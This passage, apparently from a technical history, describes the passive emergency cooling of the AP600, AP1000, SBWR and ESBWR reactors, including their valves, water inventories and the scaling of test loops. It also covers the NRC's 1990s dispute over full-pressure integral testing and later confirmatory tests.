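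Taylor and colleagues recalled that passive cooling began as "an intriguing but low priority part" of the programme, because it needed much development and a different design philosophy. In 1985 EPRI started to investigate small, innovative plants of up to 600 MWe. *AP600; A simplified, passive APWR plant design*, a 1989 Westinghouse paper, traces the company's concept to an earlier sketch of a 10 MWe reactor to provide secure power for military bases. The Department of Energy began to support the work in 1986. After a design competition, EPRI chose two concepts for development, AP600 from a team led by Westinghouse and SBWR from a team led by General Electric. By 1989 utilities in several countries had become more interested in passive plants, but Taylor and colleagues cautioned that investors would want to see more work first.

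EPRI gathered the buyers' demands in a Utility Requirements Document. Westinghouse, a reactor vendor, describes itself as a principal participant in developing it.

The most important requirement for the passive plants was that operators should not have to act for three days after a design basis event to protect the plant or the public. A design basis event is an accident that the regulator requires a plant to withstand, such as a break in its largest pipe. The requirement applied one lesson of Three Mile Island, that a plant's safety should not depend on people quickly working out what has gone wrong.

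The utilities also wanted simple, rugged plants that used proven technology and needed no prototype. In *Westinghouse AP600 Advanced Nuclear Plant Design*, Gangloff argued that 40 years of experience with light-water components made a demonstration plant unnecessary, although Westinghouse still had to test the new cooling systems. Weinberg and colleagues had called for a prototype, and Lidsky's licensing by test required one. A utility that refused to wait for a prototype could not have ordered PIUS, the modular gas-cooled reactor or PRISM.

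The National Research Council lists other targets from the document. Core damage had to occur less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, and a break in a six-inch pipe had to leave the fuel undamaged. Builders had to finish a 600 MWe plant within 42 months of pouring the first concrete. Its electricity had to be 10% cheaper than power from non-nuclear alternatives after ten years, and 20% cheaper after thirty. Many of these targets concern cost and construction, which advocates of replacement had expected to improve once the reactor was safe enough.

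### A pipe break with no outside power

AP600 and the larger AP1000, whose core produces 3,400 MW of heat, respond to an accident in the same way. Suppose a pipe carrying the AP1000's reactor water breaks, the plant loses outside power and the diesel generators fail to start. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the company's technical description for the regulator, sets out what should happen after the control rods stop the chain reaction.

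Two makeup tanks, each holding about 71 cubic metres of cold, boron-rich water, stand slightly above the reactor's pipes. An always-open pipe connects the top of each tank to the reactor's piping, which keeps the tank at the reactor's pressure of about 155 atmospheres. When valves below the tank open, cold water sinks into the reactor vessel and hot water rises into the tank to replace it. If a pipe break has drained the piping enough for steam to fill it, steam enters the tank instead and the tank drains faster. Conventional plants use high-pressure pumps to inject water.

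**Accumulators.** Two more tanks hold water under compressed nitrogen at about 50 atmospheres. When the reactor's pressure falls below that level, the gas pushes the water through check valves into the vessel for several minutes. Conventional pressurized water reactors also have accumulators.

**Staged depressurization.** The largest store of water inside the containment is a tank of about 2,100 cubic metres, which also supplies water for refuelling. It sits just above the reactor's pipes, so gravity puts little pressure behind its water, and the tank can drain into the reactor only after the reactor has lost almost all its pressure. The plant therefore vents steam from the reactor in four stages. A falling water level in the makeup tanks triggers the first stage, and timers trigger the next two. These three stages release steam from the pressurizer into the large tank, where it condenses.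 About 20 minutes into the accident, when the level in the makeup tanks has fallen further, the fourth stage opens wide vents from the main pipes directly into the containment.

Water from the large tank can now drain into the reactor by gravity. By the time the tank is low, water escaping from the reactor has flooded the bottom of the containment to above the reactor's pipes. More valves then open, and this water flows back through screens to the core. Loose insulation could clog the screens, so Westinghouse specifies metal insulation, which sheds no fibres, near the pipes.

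A heat exchanger made of C-shaped tubes hangs in the large tank. Hot reactor water rises into the tubes, cools and sinks back to the reactor. This circuit is most useful when the plant has lost power but every pipe is intact, because it removes decay heat without draining any reactor water. The water in the tank starts to boil after about two hours. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment, and a gutter returns the water to the tank.

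**Steel containment.** By either route, the heat ends up at the containment wall, a steel cylinder nearly 40 metres across inside a concrete building. The containment chapter of Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes how air and water cool the wall. Outside air enters the concrete building, flows down an outer passage, turns at the bottom, rises along the hot steel and leaves through a chimney. This path is always open. In an accident, water also runs from a roof tank into a bucket above the dome, spreads over the steel in a thin film and evaporates.

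### Which valves must open

Westinghouse's *AP1000 Nuclear Power Plant*, a current description of the design, claims that these systems use no pumps, fans or diesels, "except for a few simple valves". The depressurization system alone has 20 valves. Four are normally open, and the other 16 must open for all four stages to work fully.

| System | What has to open | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Makeup tanks | One of two air-operated valves below each tank | A signal, or the loss of air pressure or electricity |
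| Accumulators | Check valves | The pressure difference across them |
| Depressurization, stages 1 to 3 | Two motor-driven valves in each of six lines | Batteries |
| Depressurization, stage 4 | An explosive valve in each of four lines | A battery-powered signal that fires a charge |
| Drain from the large tank | Explosive valves, then check valves | A battery-powered signal, then the weight of the water |
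| Return of water from the containment floor | Explosive valves, with check valves in some lines | A battery-powered signal, then the weight of the water |
| Heat exchanger | Air-operated valves at its outlet | A signal, or the loss of air pressure |
| Roof tank | A valve in any one of three paths | In two paths, a signal or the loss of air or battery power; in the third, a motor |
| Air along the containment | Nothing | Nothing |

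In the IAEA's terms, the airflow is grade B, the accumulators are grade C, and most of the rest is grade D. According to the NRC's *Changes Related to LCO 3.6.6, Passive Containment Cooling System (PCS)* (2015), any one of the three paths from the roof tank can deliver enough water. Westinghouse chose a different kind of valve for the third path after its risk calculations showed that a single fault might disable several similar valves.

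The plant can survive even the loss of its batteries as long as its pipes are intact, because the valves for the heat exchanger and the roof tank open by themselves. After a pipe break it still needs batteries, because without them the explosive valves below the large tank would stay shut once the makeup tanks and accumulators had emptied. Westinghouse guards against this with four separate divisions of batteries. Its general description of AP1000 (Westinghouse, 2003) states that any three are enough to shut the plant down safely. If the plant has no mains or diesel power for 24 hours, it depressurizes automatically, so the valves open before the main batteries run flat and do not have to move again.

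The IAEA's debate over which devices count as passive applies to these check valves. Westinghouse's safety analysis assumes that a check valve may stick, except for those on the accumulators and makeup tanks. According to Gangloff, risk calculations also led the company to install powered valves alongside several of the important check valves, which added active parts to a passive system. The designers had used the calculations to find and fix a weakness, although critics had complained that such calculations settled nothing.

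As with PIUS's density locks, the worry is that the vents might open when nothing serious is wrong. An unnecessary depressurization would release reactor water and steam into the containment and require a long shutdown and a clean-up. Westinghouse therefore requires signals from two separate cabinets before a fourth-stage valve can fire. It also kept ordinary pumps and two diesel generators, which should deal with most disturbances before the passive systems have to act. The safety case does not depend on this equipment, so the owner can buy and maintain it to less demanding standards.

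### Three days of water

The decay-heat formula gives a rough idea of how much water three days of cooling requires. For a 3,400 MW core that has run for a year, the decay heat over 72 hours adds up to the energy of 1,156 seconds, or about 19 minutes, at full power. Evaporating a kilogram of boiling water takes about 2.26 megajoules, so the amount needed is

$$\frac{3400\ \text{MW} \times 1156\ \text{s}}{2.26\ \text{MJ/kg}} \approx 1{,}700{,}000\ \text{kg}$$

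or about 1,700 tonnes.

Winters, Corletti and Hayashi (2003), in *Study of Cost Effective Large Advanced Pressurized Water Reactors*, give the volume of AP1000's roof tank as 800,000 US gallons (about 3,000 tonnes of water), roughly 75% more than the example requires. Some of the water runs down the steel and drains away without evaporating, and the tank also holds a reserve for fighting fires. The containment must also shed the heat stored in the reactor's metal and water, although the rising air removes some heat, and so does warming the water before it evaporates.

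The tank's outlet pipes start at different heights. As the water level drops, fewer of them carry water, so the flow decreases to match the falling decay heat without a control system.

Three days after shutdown, a 3,400 MW core still produces about 11 MW of heat, enough to boil away some 400 tonnes of water a day. Operators are supposed to have started refilling the roof tank by then. A tank at ground level holds enough water for four more days, but operators need pumps to lift it. The gas-cooled reactor and PRISM would not need a refill because air alone would remove their heat.

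The containment would hold beyond three days even if nobody refilled the tank. For AP600, Gangloff reports a calculation of this case in which the pressure rises slowly and peaks after about two weeks at 90% of the containment's design pressure. For AP1000, Westinghouse claimed in 2003 that with air cooling alone the containment would stay well below its failure pressure for at least 24 hours. This case is harsher because it assumes no water from the start, so the two periods cannot be used to compare the plants.

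### SBWR and ESBWR

General Electric's Simplified Boiling Water Reactor (SBWR) has no pumps to drive water through the core, even in normal operation. Boiling water is lighter than the cooler water around it, so it rises through the core while the cooler water sinks along the sides of the vessel. This circulation needs a large vessel, which has the advantage of holding more water above the fuel when an accident begins.

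If the plant loses power but its pipes are intact, steam flows from the reactor to an isolation condenser, a set of tubes in a pool high in the building. The steam turns back into water and runs down to the reactor. The valve that starts this flow opens by itself if it loses power. General Electric brought back the isolation condenser from early boiling water reactors.

After a pipe break, depressurization valves let the steam out of the reactor, and water drains in from pools above the core. As in AP1000, this step depends on batteries to fire explosive valves. Steam in the containment rises to a separate set of condensers. The water they produce flows back to the pools inside the containment and from there to the reactor. In ESBWR, the larger successor to SBWR, no valve has to open to start these containment condensers.

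ESBWR, the Economic Simplified Boiling Water Reactor, produces 4,500 MW of heat and about 1,535 MWe, compared with 600 MWe for SBWR. Its designers made the core shorter than in a conventional boiling water reactor to reduce its resistance to natural circulation. Both sets of condensers sit in a pool outside the containment, with enough water to absorb 72 hours of decay heat. By the same calculation as for AP1000, removing that heat would boil away about 2,300 tonnes of water. The steam escapes to the atmosphere, and low-pressure water sources can refill the pool.

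Conventional boiling water reactors adjust their power partly by changing the speed of the pumps that circulate water through the core. ESBWR has no such pumps, so its operators can instead change the temperature of the water returning from the turbine. Natural circulation therefore affected normal operation as well as emergency cooling, and General Electric changed normal operation more than Westinghouse did.

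### Fewer valves, pumps and cables

The vendors presented passive cooling as a way to simplify the plant as well as make it safer. An emergency pump in a conventional plant needs a guaranteed power supply, cooling water, ventilation and a building that can withstand an earthquake. Its backup diesel generator needs fuel tanks, a starting system and an air supply. If a raised tank can replace the pump, the designer can remove most of this supporting equipment or build it to ordinary commercial standards. EPRI expected such a plant to be quicker to build and easier to maintain.

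Published estimates of the savings differ. The first three columns of figures compare the design with a conventional pressurized water reactor, and the last with a conventional boiling water reactor.

| Reduction | AP600, Taylor and colleagues, 1989 | AP600, National Research Council, 1992 | AP1000, Westinghouse, 2003 | SBWR, National Research Council, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valves | 60% | 60% | 50% | 16% |
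| Pumps | 50% (large pumps) | 35% (large pumps) | 36% | 73% (large pumps) |
| Piping | 60% | 75% (nuclear part of the plant) | 83% (safety-grade pipe) | – |
| Control cable | 80% | 80% (nuclear part of the plant) | 87% (described only as cable) | – |
| Ventilation ducting | 35% | 80% | – | – |
| Earthquake-resistant building volume | 60% | 50% | 56% | – |

The 1989 and 1992 figures for AP600 both come from Westinghouse and EPRI, so the later set is not an independent check on the earlier one. Part of the difference is due to scope, because the National Research Council's figure for piping covers only the nuclear part of the plant, where passive cooling removes the most equipment. Scope does not explain the figures for pumps, or why the saving in ducting more than doubles. The AP600 design was unfinished when Taylor and colleagues wrote, and the estimates may have changed as the work went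 on.

According to all the sources, the pressurized designs need at most about half as many valves as a conventional plant, and far less cable. These are counts of parts, and a lower count does not translate directly into a lower price. The AP1000 needs fewer pumps, but it also needs large explosive valves, a steel containment that transfers heat to the outside, and a building that can support 3,000 tonnes of water above the containment during an earthquake.

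### Why AP600 became AP1000

In 1989 Taylor and colleagues wrote that a passive plant could in theory be any size, but that plants well above 600 MWe would probably be impractical or too expensive because their reactor vessels and cooling tanks would be too large.

Edwin Kintner, who chaired the utilities' steering committee, was less sure. In a statement from the same year, quoted by the National Research Council, he called the choice of 600 MWe "more or less arbitrary". It was partly a marketing decision, since some utilities had wanted a plant of about that size and the committee did not want the passive plant to compete directly with the 1,200 MWe evolutionary one. Kintner added that work by General Electric and Westinghouse indicated that 900 to 1,000 MWe was feasible, but that nobody in the United States had done enough design or experimental work to know the limit.

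Westinghouse at first defended the smaller size. Gangloff wrote that AP600 "defies assumptions about economies of scale" and could compete with the largest plants then in design. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company later developed AP1000, with nearly twice the output, to reduce the cost of electricity. Reactors were cheap to run but expensive to build, and the larger version would spread the cost of much the same buildings over more output. Westinghouse estimated that the third plant in a series would cost $1,100 to $1,200 per kilowatt, excluding interest during construction.

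Westinghouse had strong reasons to change AP600 as little as possible. The design had been through a long regulatory review, and each unchanged part made it easier to reuse the tests and analysis. Winters and colleagues explain that the designers therefore raised the power within AP600's existing footprint. They lengthened the core, enlarged the steam generators and main pumps, and made the containment nearly 8 metres taller without widening it. Core power rose by 76%, from 1,933 to 3,400 MW.

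The emergency cooling did not have to grow in proportion, because the flow from a raised tank depends on the pipe as well as the tank:

$$\text{flow} \propto \sqrt{\frac{\text{driving pressure}}{\text{resistance of the line}}}$$

Westinghouse cut the resistance of the lines from the makeup tanks to 64% of its earlier value. The formula predicts that this will raise the flow by a factor of 1/√0.64, or 1.25, which matches the increase Winters and colleagues list. Westinghouse also widened the fourth-stage vents from 10 to 14 inches in diameter. Their resistance fell to 28% of its old value, and their capacity rose by 89%, as the formula predicts.

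The tanks changed much less. The makeup tanks grew by a quarter, and the accumulators stayed the same size. The large tank inside the containment held only 6% more water, because more accurate level gauges allowed Westinghouse to fill it higher. Wider pipes and vents supplied most of the extra flow, although EPRI's managers had expected bulky components to limit the size of a passive plant.

The larger AP1000 used up some of AP600's spare capacity. The roof tank grew by 38%, only half as much as the power. By the evaporation example, AP600's tank of about 2,200 tonnes held more than twice the water its core would require, while AP1000's holds about 1.75 times its own core's requirement. The containment's design pressure had to rise by about a third. For a break in the largest pipe, Gangloff put AP600's hottest cladding about 260 °C below the regulatory limit, while Westinghouse's 2003 description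 of AP1000 gives a margin of 42 °C. The two calculations may have used different assumptions, but a difference this large suggests a real loss of margin.

AP600 had a lower power density than conventional plants, which brought it a little closer to its rivals. Kintner welcomed this, saying that sizes and power densities in existing reactors had been "pushed too far, too quickly". AP1000 also gave up this feature, and produces about 110 kW per litre of core, slightly more than the 100 kW of an ordinary large pressurized water reactor.

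### What the designs shared with their rivals, and what they kept

Gangloff gives AP600 a calculated core damage frequency of 1.7 in ten million per reactor-year, about 1/300 of the 5 in 100,000 for a typical existing plant. Passive cooling should help a great deal when a plant loses outside power, and the calculated frequency of core damage from such accidents fell from 6.6 in a million to one in a billion. Pipe breaks, after which many valves must still open, account for about four-fifths of the remaining risk.

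Much of the overall improvement comes from the conventional equipment that Westinghouse kept as a backup. Without the pumps, diesels and other non-safety systems, AP600's core damage frequency rises to 7.7 in a million. By this measure, the passive systems alone make the plant about six times safer than an existing one, and adding the conventional equipment makes it about 45 times safer again. AP600's very low published figure depends on both, which is traditional defence in depth.

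Both vendors also continued to plan for melted fuel. In AP1000, operators can flood the space around the reactor vessel to cool the vessel from outside and keep the molten core from breaking through. ESBWR has a structure below the vessel to catch and cool a molten core. The light-water designs thus adopted their rivals' method of removing decay heat without pumps, but not the aim of a core that could survive without any added system.

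| | AP600 and AP1000 | SBWR and ESBWR | Proposed replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared:** decay heat removed without pumps or outside power | Yes, for three days before a refill | Yes, for three days before a refill | Yes, for at least a week in PIUS and with no fixed limit in the other two |
| **Shared:** no operator action at first | Three days | Three days | A week or more |
| **Kept:** power density | AP600 below conventional plants; AP1000 about 110 kW per litre | SBWR below conventional boiling water reactors | PIUS 72 kW per litre; early gas-cooled module about 3; PRISM a few hundred |
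| **Kept:** fuel | Uranium oxide in metal tubes | Uranium oxide in metal tubes | The same in PIUS; coated particles in the gas-cooled reactor; metal alloy in PRISM |
| **Kept:** containment | Steel shell, which now also sheds heat | Steel-lined concrete, with passive condensers | No conventional containment in the gas-cooled reactor; a steel dome added to PRISM in 1990 |
| **Kept:** reliance on valves | Yes; some need batteries | Yes; some need batteries | None has to open to start the removal of decay heat |
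| **Published core damage frequency, per reactor-year** | AP600 1.7 × 10⁻⁷; AP1000 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | ESBWR 1.65 × 10⁻⁸; the utilities' target for SBWR was below 10⁻⁵ | Hard to compare, because the gas-cooled reactor's fuel does not fail by melting |

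## Experiments and test rigs

The core damage frequencies published for the passive plants are based on the assumption that water will flow through the plants as their designers' computer programs predict. The new cooling systems had no operating history, so engineers checked the programs against physical tests. Almost all the tests used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, and most used models far smaller than a reactor.

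### How a small loop can stand in for a plant

The size, power and pressure of light-water reactors make accident experiments on a full-size plant almost impossible, so engineers use small models (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021). They run two kinds of test. Separate-effects tests examine one component, such as a valve or a tank, while integral tests use a model of the whole cooling system, so that the parts can affect one another.

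Oregon State University's APEX loop, an integral model of AP600, is a quarter of the plant's height. *Results from the NRC AP600 testing program* gives the loop's volume as 1/192 of the plant's. According to *APEX Test Facility Description*, the core consists of 48 electric rods with a heated length of 91 centimetres, which together supply up to 600 kW.

Events in a quarter-height loop happen twice as fast. Gravity drives the flow, so the water's speed depends on the square root of the height h:

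$$\text{speed} \propto \sqrt{gh}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{speed}} \propto \frac{h}{\sqrt{gh}} = \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

In a test loop a quarter of the plant's height, water moves at half the speed over a quarter of the distance, so it takes half the time. A tank that would empty in 20 minutes in the plant empties in 10 in the loop.

The heaters must warm 1/192 of the water in half the time, so they need 1/96 of the plant's power. APEX's 600 kW therefore represents about 58 MW, or 3% of AP600's full power. The fuel's output falls to that level about half a minute after shutdown, according to the decay-heat formula. The loop can reproduce nearly all of an accident after that point, but not normal operation. Its builders must also preserve the balance between driving pressure and friction in each pipe, and between the steam the core produces and the vents' capacity.

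Not everything in a test loop shrinks in proportion. A narrow vessel has more steel wall for each litre of water than a wide one, so it loses heat faster and its hot metal gives more heat back to the water. Bubbles and droplets stay the same size in a small pipe, which can change how steam and water flow together. The table compares the loops that the NRC and Westinghouse considered for AP600. The wall areas are rough estimates, calculated as if each vessel were a simple upright cylinder.

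| Loop | Height | Volume | Highest pressure | Wall area per litre of water, compared with the plant | Speed of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSA, Japan | Full | 1/30 | Full | 5 to 6 times | Same as plant |
| SPES-2, Italy | Full | 1/395 | Full | 20 times | Same as plant |
| APEX, Oregon | Quarter | 1/192 | About 27 atmospheres | 7 times | Twice as fast |
| Semiscale, Idaho (not used) | Full | About 1/1,700 | Full | 40 times | Same as plant |

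No loop in the table is best in every respect. APEX has fairly wide vessels but cannot reach AP600's operating pressure of about 155 atmospheres. SPES-2 reaches that pressure, but its vessels are so narrow that the walls affect its behavior far more than they would in a reactor.

### Loops for PIUS and the boiling water designs

ASEA-Atom tested the principle behind PIUS in a large electrically heated loop at its own laboratories. The principle came from SECURE, a reactor the company had designed to heat cities. *The secure heating reactor* reports that the loop demonstrated both the flow of water and the response to disturbances. The loop could test the most unusual part of the design, the entry of pool water at the right moment. But electric heaters have no chain reaction for the boron in the pool water to stop, so the shutdown itself still depended on calculation.

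General Electric had to show that water would drain into the SBWR's reactor by gravity and that the condensers would keep the containment cool. It tested gravity injection in GIST, a full-height loop in California with about 1/508 of the plant's volume. Toshiba's full-height GIRAFFE loop in Japan modelled the containment at 1/400 of its volume, and the Swiss PANDA loop, also full-height, modelled it at 1/25. Engineers in Italy tested full-size condensers. The NRC paid for its own loop, PUMA at Purdue University, which had a quarter of the plant's height and 1/400 of its volume.

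The containment loops had a problem that would not have appeared with pure steam, because the containment is full of nitrogen, which does not condense. In an accident, steam sweeps the nitrogen into the condenser tubes, where it can collect and keep steam away from the cold metal. The designers gave each condenser a vent to a pool at lower pressure, and the incoming steam has to push the nitrogen out through this vent. The pressure difference is small, so the vent's outlet cannot be too deep under water.

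In October 1992 NRC staff raised concerns about the design of General Electric's test facilities and the range of conditions the company planned to cover. They also questioned the company's decision to label some tests "confirmatory", which meant approval of the design would not depend on them.

### Testing AP600 piece by piece

Westinghouse tested the AP600's main components separately. Its *AP600 Response to NRC Staff Concerns* (1992) describes a model makeup tank, about a third of the height and a sixth of the width of the real one, that could run at the reactor's full pressure and temperature. Engineers wanted to measure how quickly steam would condense on the cold water and walls as the tank drained. To test the heat exchanger, they hung three full-length tubes in a large tank of water and ran them until the water boiled away.

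Engineers tested the depressurization system at full scale in Casaccia, Italy. Gangloff reports 21 releases of steam and 24 of steam mixed with water, and says the results matched the computer models.

Engineers began the containment tests by running water down a heated steel plate about 1.8 metres high. They then filled a model containment 7.3 metres tall with steam while air and water cooled the outside, and later repeated the work on a one-eighth-scale model. Gangloff concluded that the water helped but was not absolutely necessary, even at the start of an accident. Engineers also used a wind tunnel in Canada to check that high winds would not stop air from circulating around the steel shell.

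Gangloff worked for Westinghouse and wrote enthusiastically about the programme, but some of these tests were strong evidence. When engineers test a full-size valve, for example, they don't have to show that results from a smaller model apply to it. The weakness was that the engineers chose the conditions for testing each component, whereas in an accident those conditions would depend on the other components.

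### The dispute over high-pressure tests

Westinghouse at first planned to run integral tests only in the Oregon loop, which was then designed for about 20 atmospheres. NRC staff questioned the plan in August 1991. In December the agency's commissioners asked the staff for "thorough and thoughtful recommendations" on whether to require a full-pressure facility (Chilk 1991, *Review of Vendors' Test Programs to Support the Design Certification*).

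A month later, James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations (not the Taylor of EPRI), replied for the staff. In *Integral System Testing Requirements for Westinghouse's AP600 Plant* (Taylor 1992), he argued that passive systems depend on small differences in temperature, pressure or height and cannot force water past an obstruction such as a sticking check valve.

AP600's large tank shows how sensitive such a system can be. Its water can enter the reactor only when the reactor's pressure is within about 0.7 atmospheres of the containment's. Flow varies with the square root of the driving pressure, so a small error in that pressure changes the flow by about half as much in percentage terms:

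$$\frac{\Delta \text{flow}}{\text{flow}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\Delta p}{p}$$

If steam leaves the reactor a little more slowly than the designers expected and the pressure stays 0.35 atmospheres too high, the excess cancels half of the driving pressure. That is too large for the approximation, and the full square-root rule gives a 29% loss of flow. At an excess of 0.7 atmospheres, the flow stops. If a pump supplied a driving pressure of 10 atmospheres, an excess of 0.35 atmospheres would reduce the flow by less than 2%.

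The staff worried most about how the systems might affect one another while the reactor was still at high pressure. The accumulators inject water through the same line as the makeup tanks, so they can slow or stop the tanks' flow and delay the next set of vents, which open as the level in the tanks falls. Once the accumulators are empty, their nitrogen enters the reactor and may slow the fall in pressure further. Early NRC calculations showed some sequences of this kind that might uncover the core. Taylor warned readers to view the results with "extreme caution", because nobody had checked the computer programs against suitable tests.

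He also cited the precedent of plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, the maker of the Three Mile Island reactor. Engineers fully understood those plants only after the accident, when they ran tests in a full-height, full-pressure loop. The staff said that instead of testing, Westinghouse could add a reliable high-pressure injection system and depend less on the passive ones.

Westinghouse refused to add the pumps. Its representative said they would go against the simplicity on which the AP600 was based, according to minutes of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Need for Integral System Testing (IST) in Support of AP600 Design* (1992).

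The company also argued that passive cooling is most difficult at low pressure. A kilogram of steam occupies more than 150 times as much space at atmospheric pressure as at AP600's operating pressure, so venting is hardest near the end of depressurization. At high pressure, Westinghouse expected the makeup tanks to make up for lost water. Cold water would flow from a tank into the reactor at about 5 kilograms a second even if the pipe above the tank were full of hot water, and faster once steam filled the pipe. The accumulators might interrupt this flow, but they would supply more water than the tanks would have.

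This was a good argument about each tank, but it did not show what would happen when all of them acted on the same reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group that advises the commissioners, thought the staff had made a good case but that neither side had done enough work to be convincing. In *Requirements for Full-Height, Full-Pressure Integral System Testing* (1992), the committee said the technically sound course would be to finish Westinghouse's existing tests and then decide. The certification schedule left no time for that, so it recommended starting a joint high-pressure programme at once.

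The day before the committee sent its letter, Westinghouse had offered to convert SPES, an existing full-height loop in Italy, to AP600's layout. Its *Proposed Cooperative NRC/W AP600 Integral Systems Testing Program* (1992) still maintained that the company's original programme was enough, but acknowledged that proof "beyond any reasonable doubt" would benefit from high-pressure data.

The NRC still had to decide whether it needed a high-pressure loop of its own. Taylor (1992), in *Need for NRC-Sponsored Confirmatory Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Design*, argued that the agency had to check the computer programs it used to audit Westinghouse. A new American loop would need $18 million to $20 million in extra funding, while modifying Japan's ROSA loop might cost $5 million. ROSA was large, but it had only one cold pipe in each circuit, while AP600 had two. Westinghouse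 also worried about giving its design data to countries that were developing competing reactors.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed the NRC's plan to use ROSA. Its chairman, Ward, wrote in *Full-Height, Full-Pressure Integral System Testing for the Westinghouse AP600 Passive Plant Design* (1992) that ROSA might be unnecessary now that Westinghouse had volunteered the Italian tests. In July, the committee added in *Integral System and Separate Effects Testing* (1992) that ROSA's differences from AP600 would make its results hard to explain. It also found defects in the Italian loop, including a pressurizer with the wrong proportions, and asked Westinghouse to correct them. The NRC went ahead with ROSA anyway and announced an agreement with the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute in October (NRC 1992).

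### What the AP600 loops showed

Engineers ran 13 tests at SPES-2, the converted Italian loop, covering small pipe breaks, ruptured steam generator tubes and a broken steam line. At Oregon State, according to Gangloff, Westinghouse simulated 30 small-break accidents and found that the core would have stayed adequately cooled throughout. The company used some of the test data to refine its computer programs as well as to check them.

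The NRC's tests in Japan provided a more independent check. Rhee, Kukita and Schultz (1995), in *NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing*, report that the core stayed cool in all 14 simulated accidents. Ten were breaks in the reactor's pipes or the lines to its safety systems. The others were a ruptured steam generator tube, a broken steam line, a total loss of power and an accidental opening of the vents.

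The tests also allayed engineers' fear that steam would condense violently on the cold water in the makeup tanks. Hot water from the reactor had already circulated into the tanks and warmed the top layer. As the pressure fell, some of this warm water turned to steam, which helped the tanks drain. When too little steam formed, draining started later, but the core still did not overheat.

Rhee and colleagues identified three effects that needed closer study. Condensing steam caused pressure swings and water hammer, in which moving water slams into a pipe or valve. Water returning from the heat exchanger created large temperature differences in a main pipe, which can strain the metal. After the last vents opened, the whole system oscillated until water from the large tank had reduced boiling in the core. The results confirmed both Westinghouse's claim that the passive systems would cool the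 core and the staff's view that they could learn something from a large, high-pressure loop.

All these results came from scale models, so their value depended on the scaling. *Comparative Study of Station Blackout Counterpart Tests in APEX and ROSA/AP600* compared the same loss-of-power accident in two very different test loops and found reasonable agreement in when they depressurized and how fast their tanks drained. This is good evidence for the scaling method, although two models can agree with each other and still differ from the plant.

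Wulff and Rohatgi carried out a broader check for the NRC in *System Scaling for the Westinghouse AP600 Pressurized Water Reactor* (1998). They examined 127 physical effects during a one-inch pipe break and classed 75 as important. They counted a test loop as a fair match for an effect if the number measuring that effect's influence in the loop was between half and twice the plant's value. With two exceptions, at least one of the three loops reproduced each important effect in each phase of the accident. They also found serious limitations in the earlier scaling studies by Westinghouse and an NRC contractor.

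Because a factor of two is a generous standard and different loops matched the plant in different phases, the tests could not replace the computer programs that combined their results into a prediction for AP600. The safety committee had complained in 1992 that Westinghouse planned to rely mainly on an older, simpler program, and called this a step backwards.

For AP1000, engineers modified APEX to match the larger plant. NRC's *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* (2005) describes eight tests between June 2003 and July 2004, each with two or more failures in the passive systems. The core did not heat up in most of them, but in some pipe breaks the water level in the core fell low when two of the four final vents failed to open. The steam also carried much water out through the vents, so the programs had to allow for this loss. The tests simulated accidents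 beyond those the regulator required the plant to withstand, but they showed how much AP1000 depends on the final vents.

### Full-scale tests of the alternatives

Licensing by test, which Lidsky proposed, meant staging an accident on a complete reactor, so there would have been no need to scale up results from a smaller rig. In 1986, operators of EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, switched off its main pumps at full power without inserting the control rods. The reactor shut down on its own, undamaged.

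The modular gas-cooled reactor had a comparable test in 2023, at the HTR-PM plant in Shidao Bay, China. The plant has two reactors that use balls of coated-particle fuel, each designed to produce 250 MW of heat. In August and September, engineers led by Zhang Zuoyi of Tsinghua University cut the power to each reactor's cooling in turn while the reactor was running at 200 MW. Temperatures stabilised after about 35 hours without emergency core cooling.

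The engineers measured temperatures in the structures around the core. The peak fuel temperature has to be calculated because the fuel balls move slowly through the reactor. The centre of a 200 MW core would be about 360 °C hotter than its edge a day after shutdown, according to the simplified formula used earlier. This leaves a wide margin below the designers' limit of roughly 1,600 °C.

The tests did not reproduce Lidsky's worst case, a total loss of helium with every control rod withdrawn. They started at 80% of design power, and the plant had been running for less than two years, so the tests could not show how well fuel from later batches would perform. They also did not cover air or water entering the core. Even so, the reactors were full size and their own fuel produced the decay heat, so the result needed no scaling. By contrast, nobody has staged a large pipe break in an AP1000 to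 see whether its tanks and vents work together as they did in the test rigs in Oregon and Japan.

### Margins and backup pumps

Since the loops could not remove every doubt about AP600, Westinghouse proposed to show that the remaining errors would not matter. Taylor (1996) describes the method in *Policy and Key Technical Issues Pertaining to the Westinghouse AP600*. The company would select the accidents that contributed most to risk, assume that only the passive systems worked, and give its computer program pessimistic inputs. If the core still had a large margin, nobody would need to estimate the probability that natural forces would move too little water.

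NRC staff accepted this method in principle but wanted Westinghouse to justify its choice of accidents and inputs. The safety committee called the method perhaps "expedient" and wanted work to continue on measuring the uncertainty for use in risk calculations. Its concern was reasonable, because a core damage frequency that counts failed valves but ignores weak flow through open ones may be too low. A large enough margin makes that error small, but only if the program calculates the flow correctly.

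The other safeguard was the ordinary pumps and diesel generators that Westinghouse had kept in the plant. Westinghouse argued that the passive systems were sufficient and that this equipment needed no regulatory oversight. *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* (Hoyle, 1994) records that the commissioners had already approved a policy on such backups. However, the staff had warned in 1992 that operators might start a pump to prevent the last vents from opening, which would create an untested combination of active and passive cooling.

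AP600 relied on natural processes to remove radioactive particles from the containment air after a core melt, whereas most existing plants used water sprays. The staff could not conclude that these processes were sufficient, and recommended an active system as well. Westinghouse proposed using its containment fans, but Taylor reported that the staff knew of no experiments to support the particle removal rate the company expected. New tests would have delayed certification, so the staff asked Westinghouse to consider alternatives, including sprays.

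## Judgements by expert panels and regulators

By the mid-1980s the US government was paying for work on several kinds of reactor and needed advice on which to support. The NRC had to decide what proof to require for designs that its rules were not written for. Neither the advisers nor the regulators could examine a working plant of any of the new types, so they relied mainly on drawings, calculations and small-scale tests.

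### Oak Ridge's review of the options

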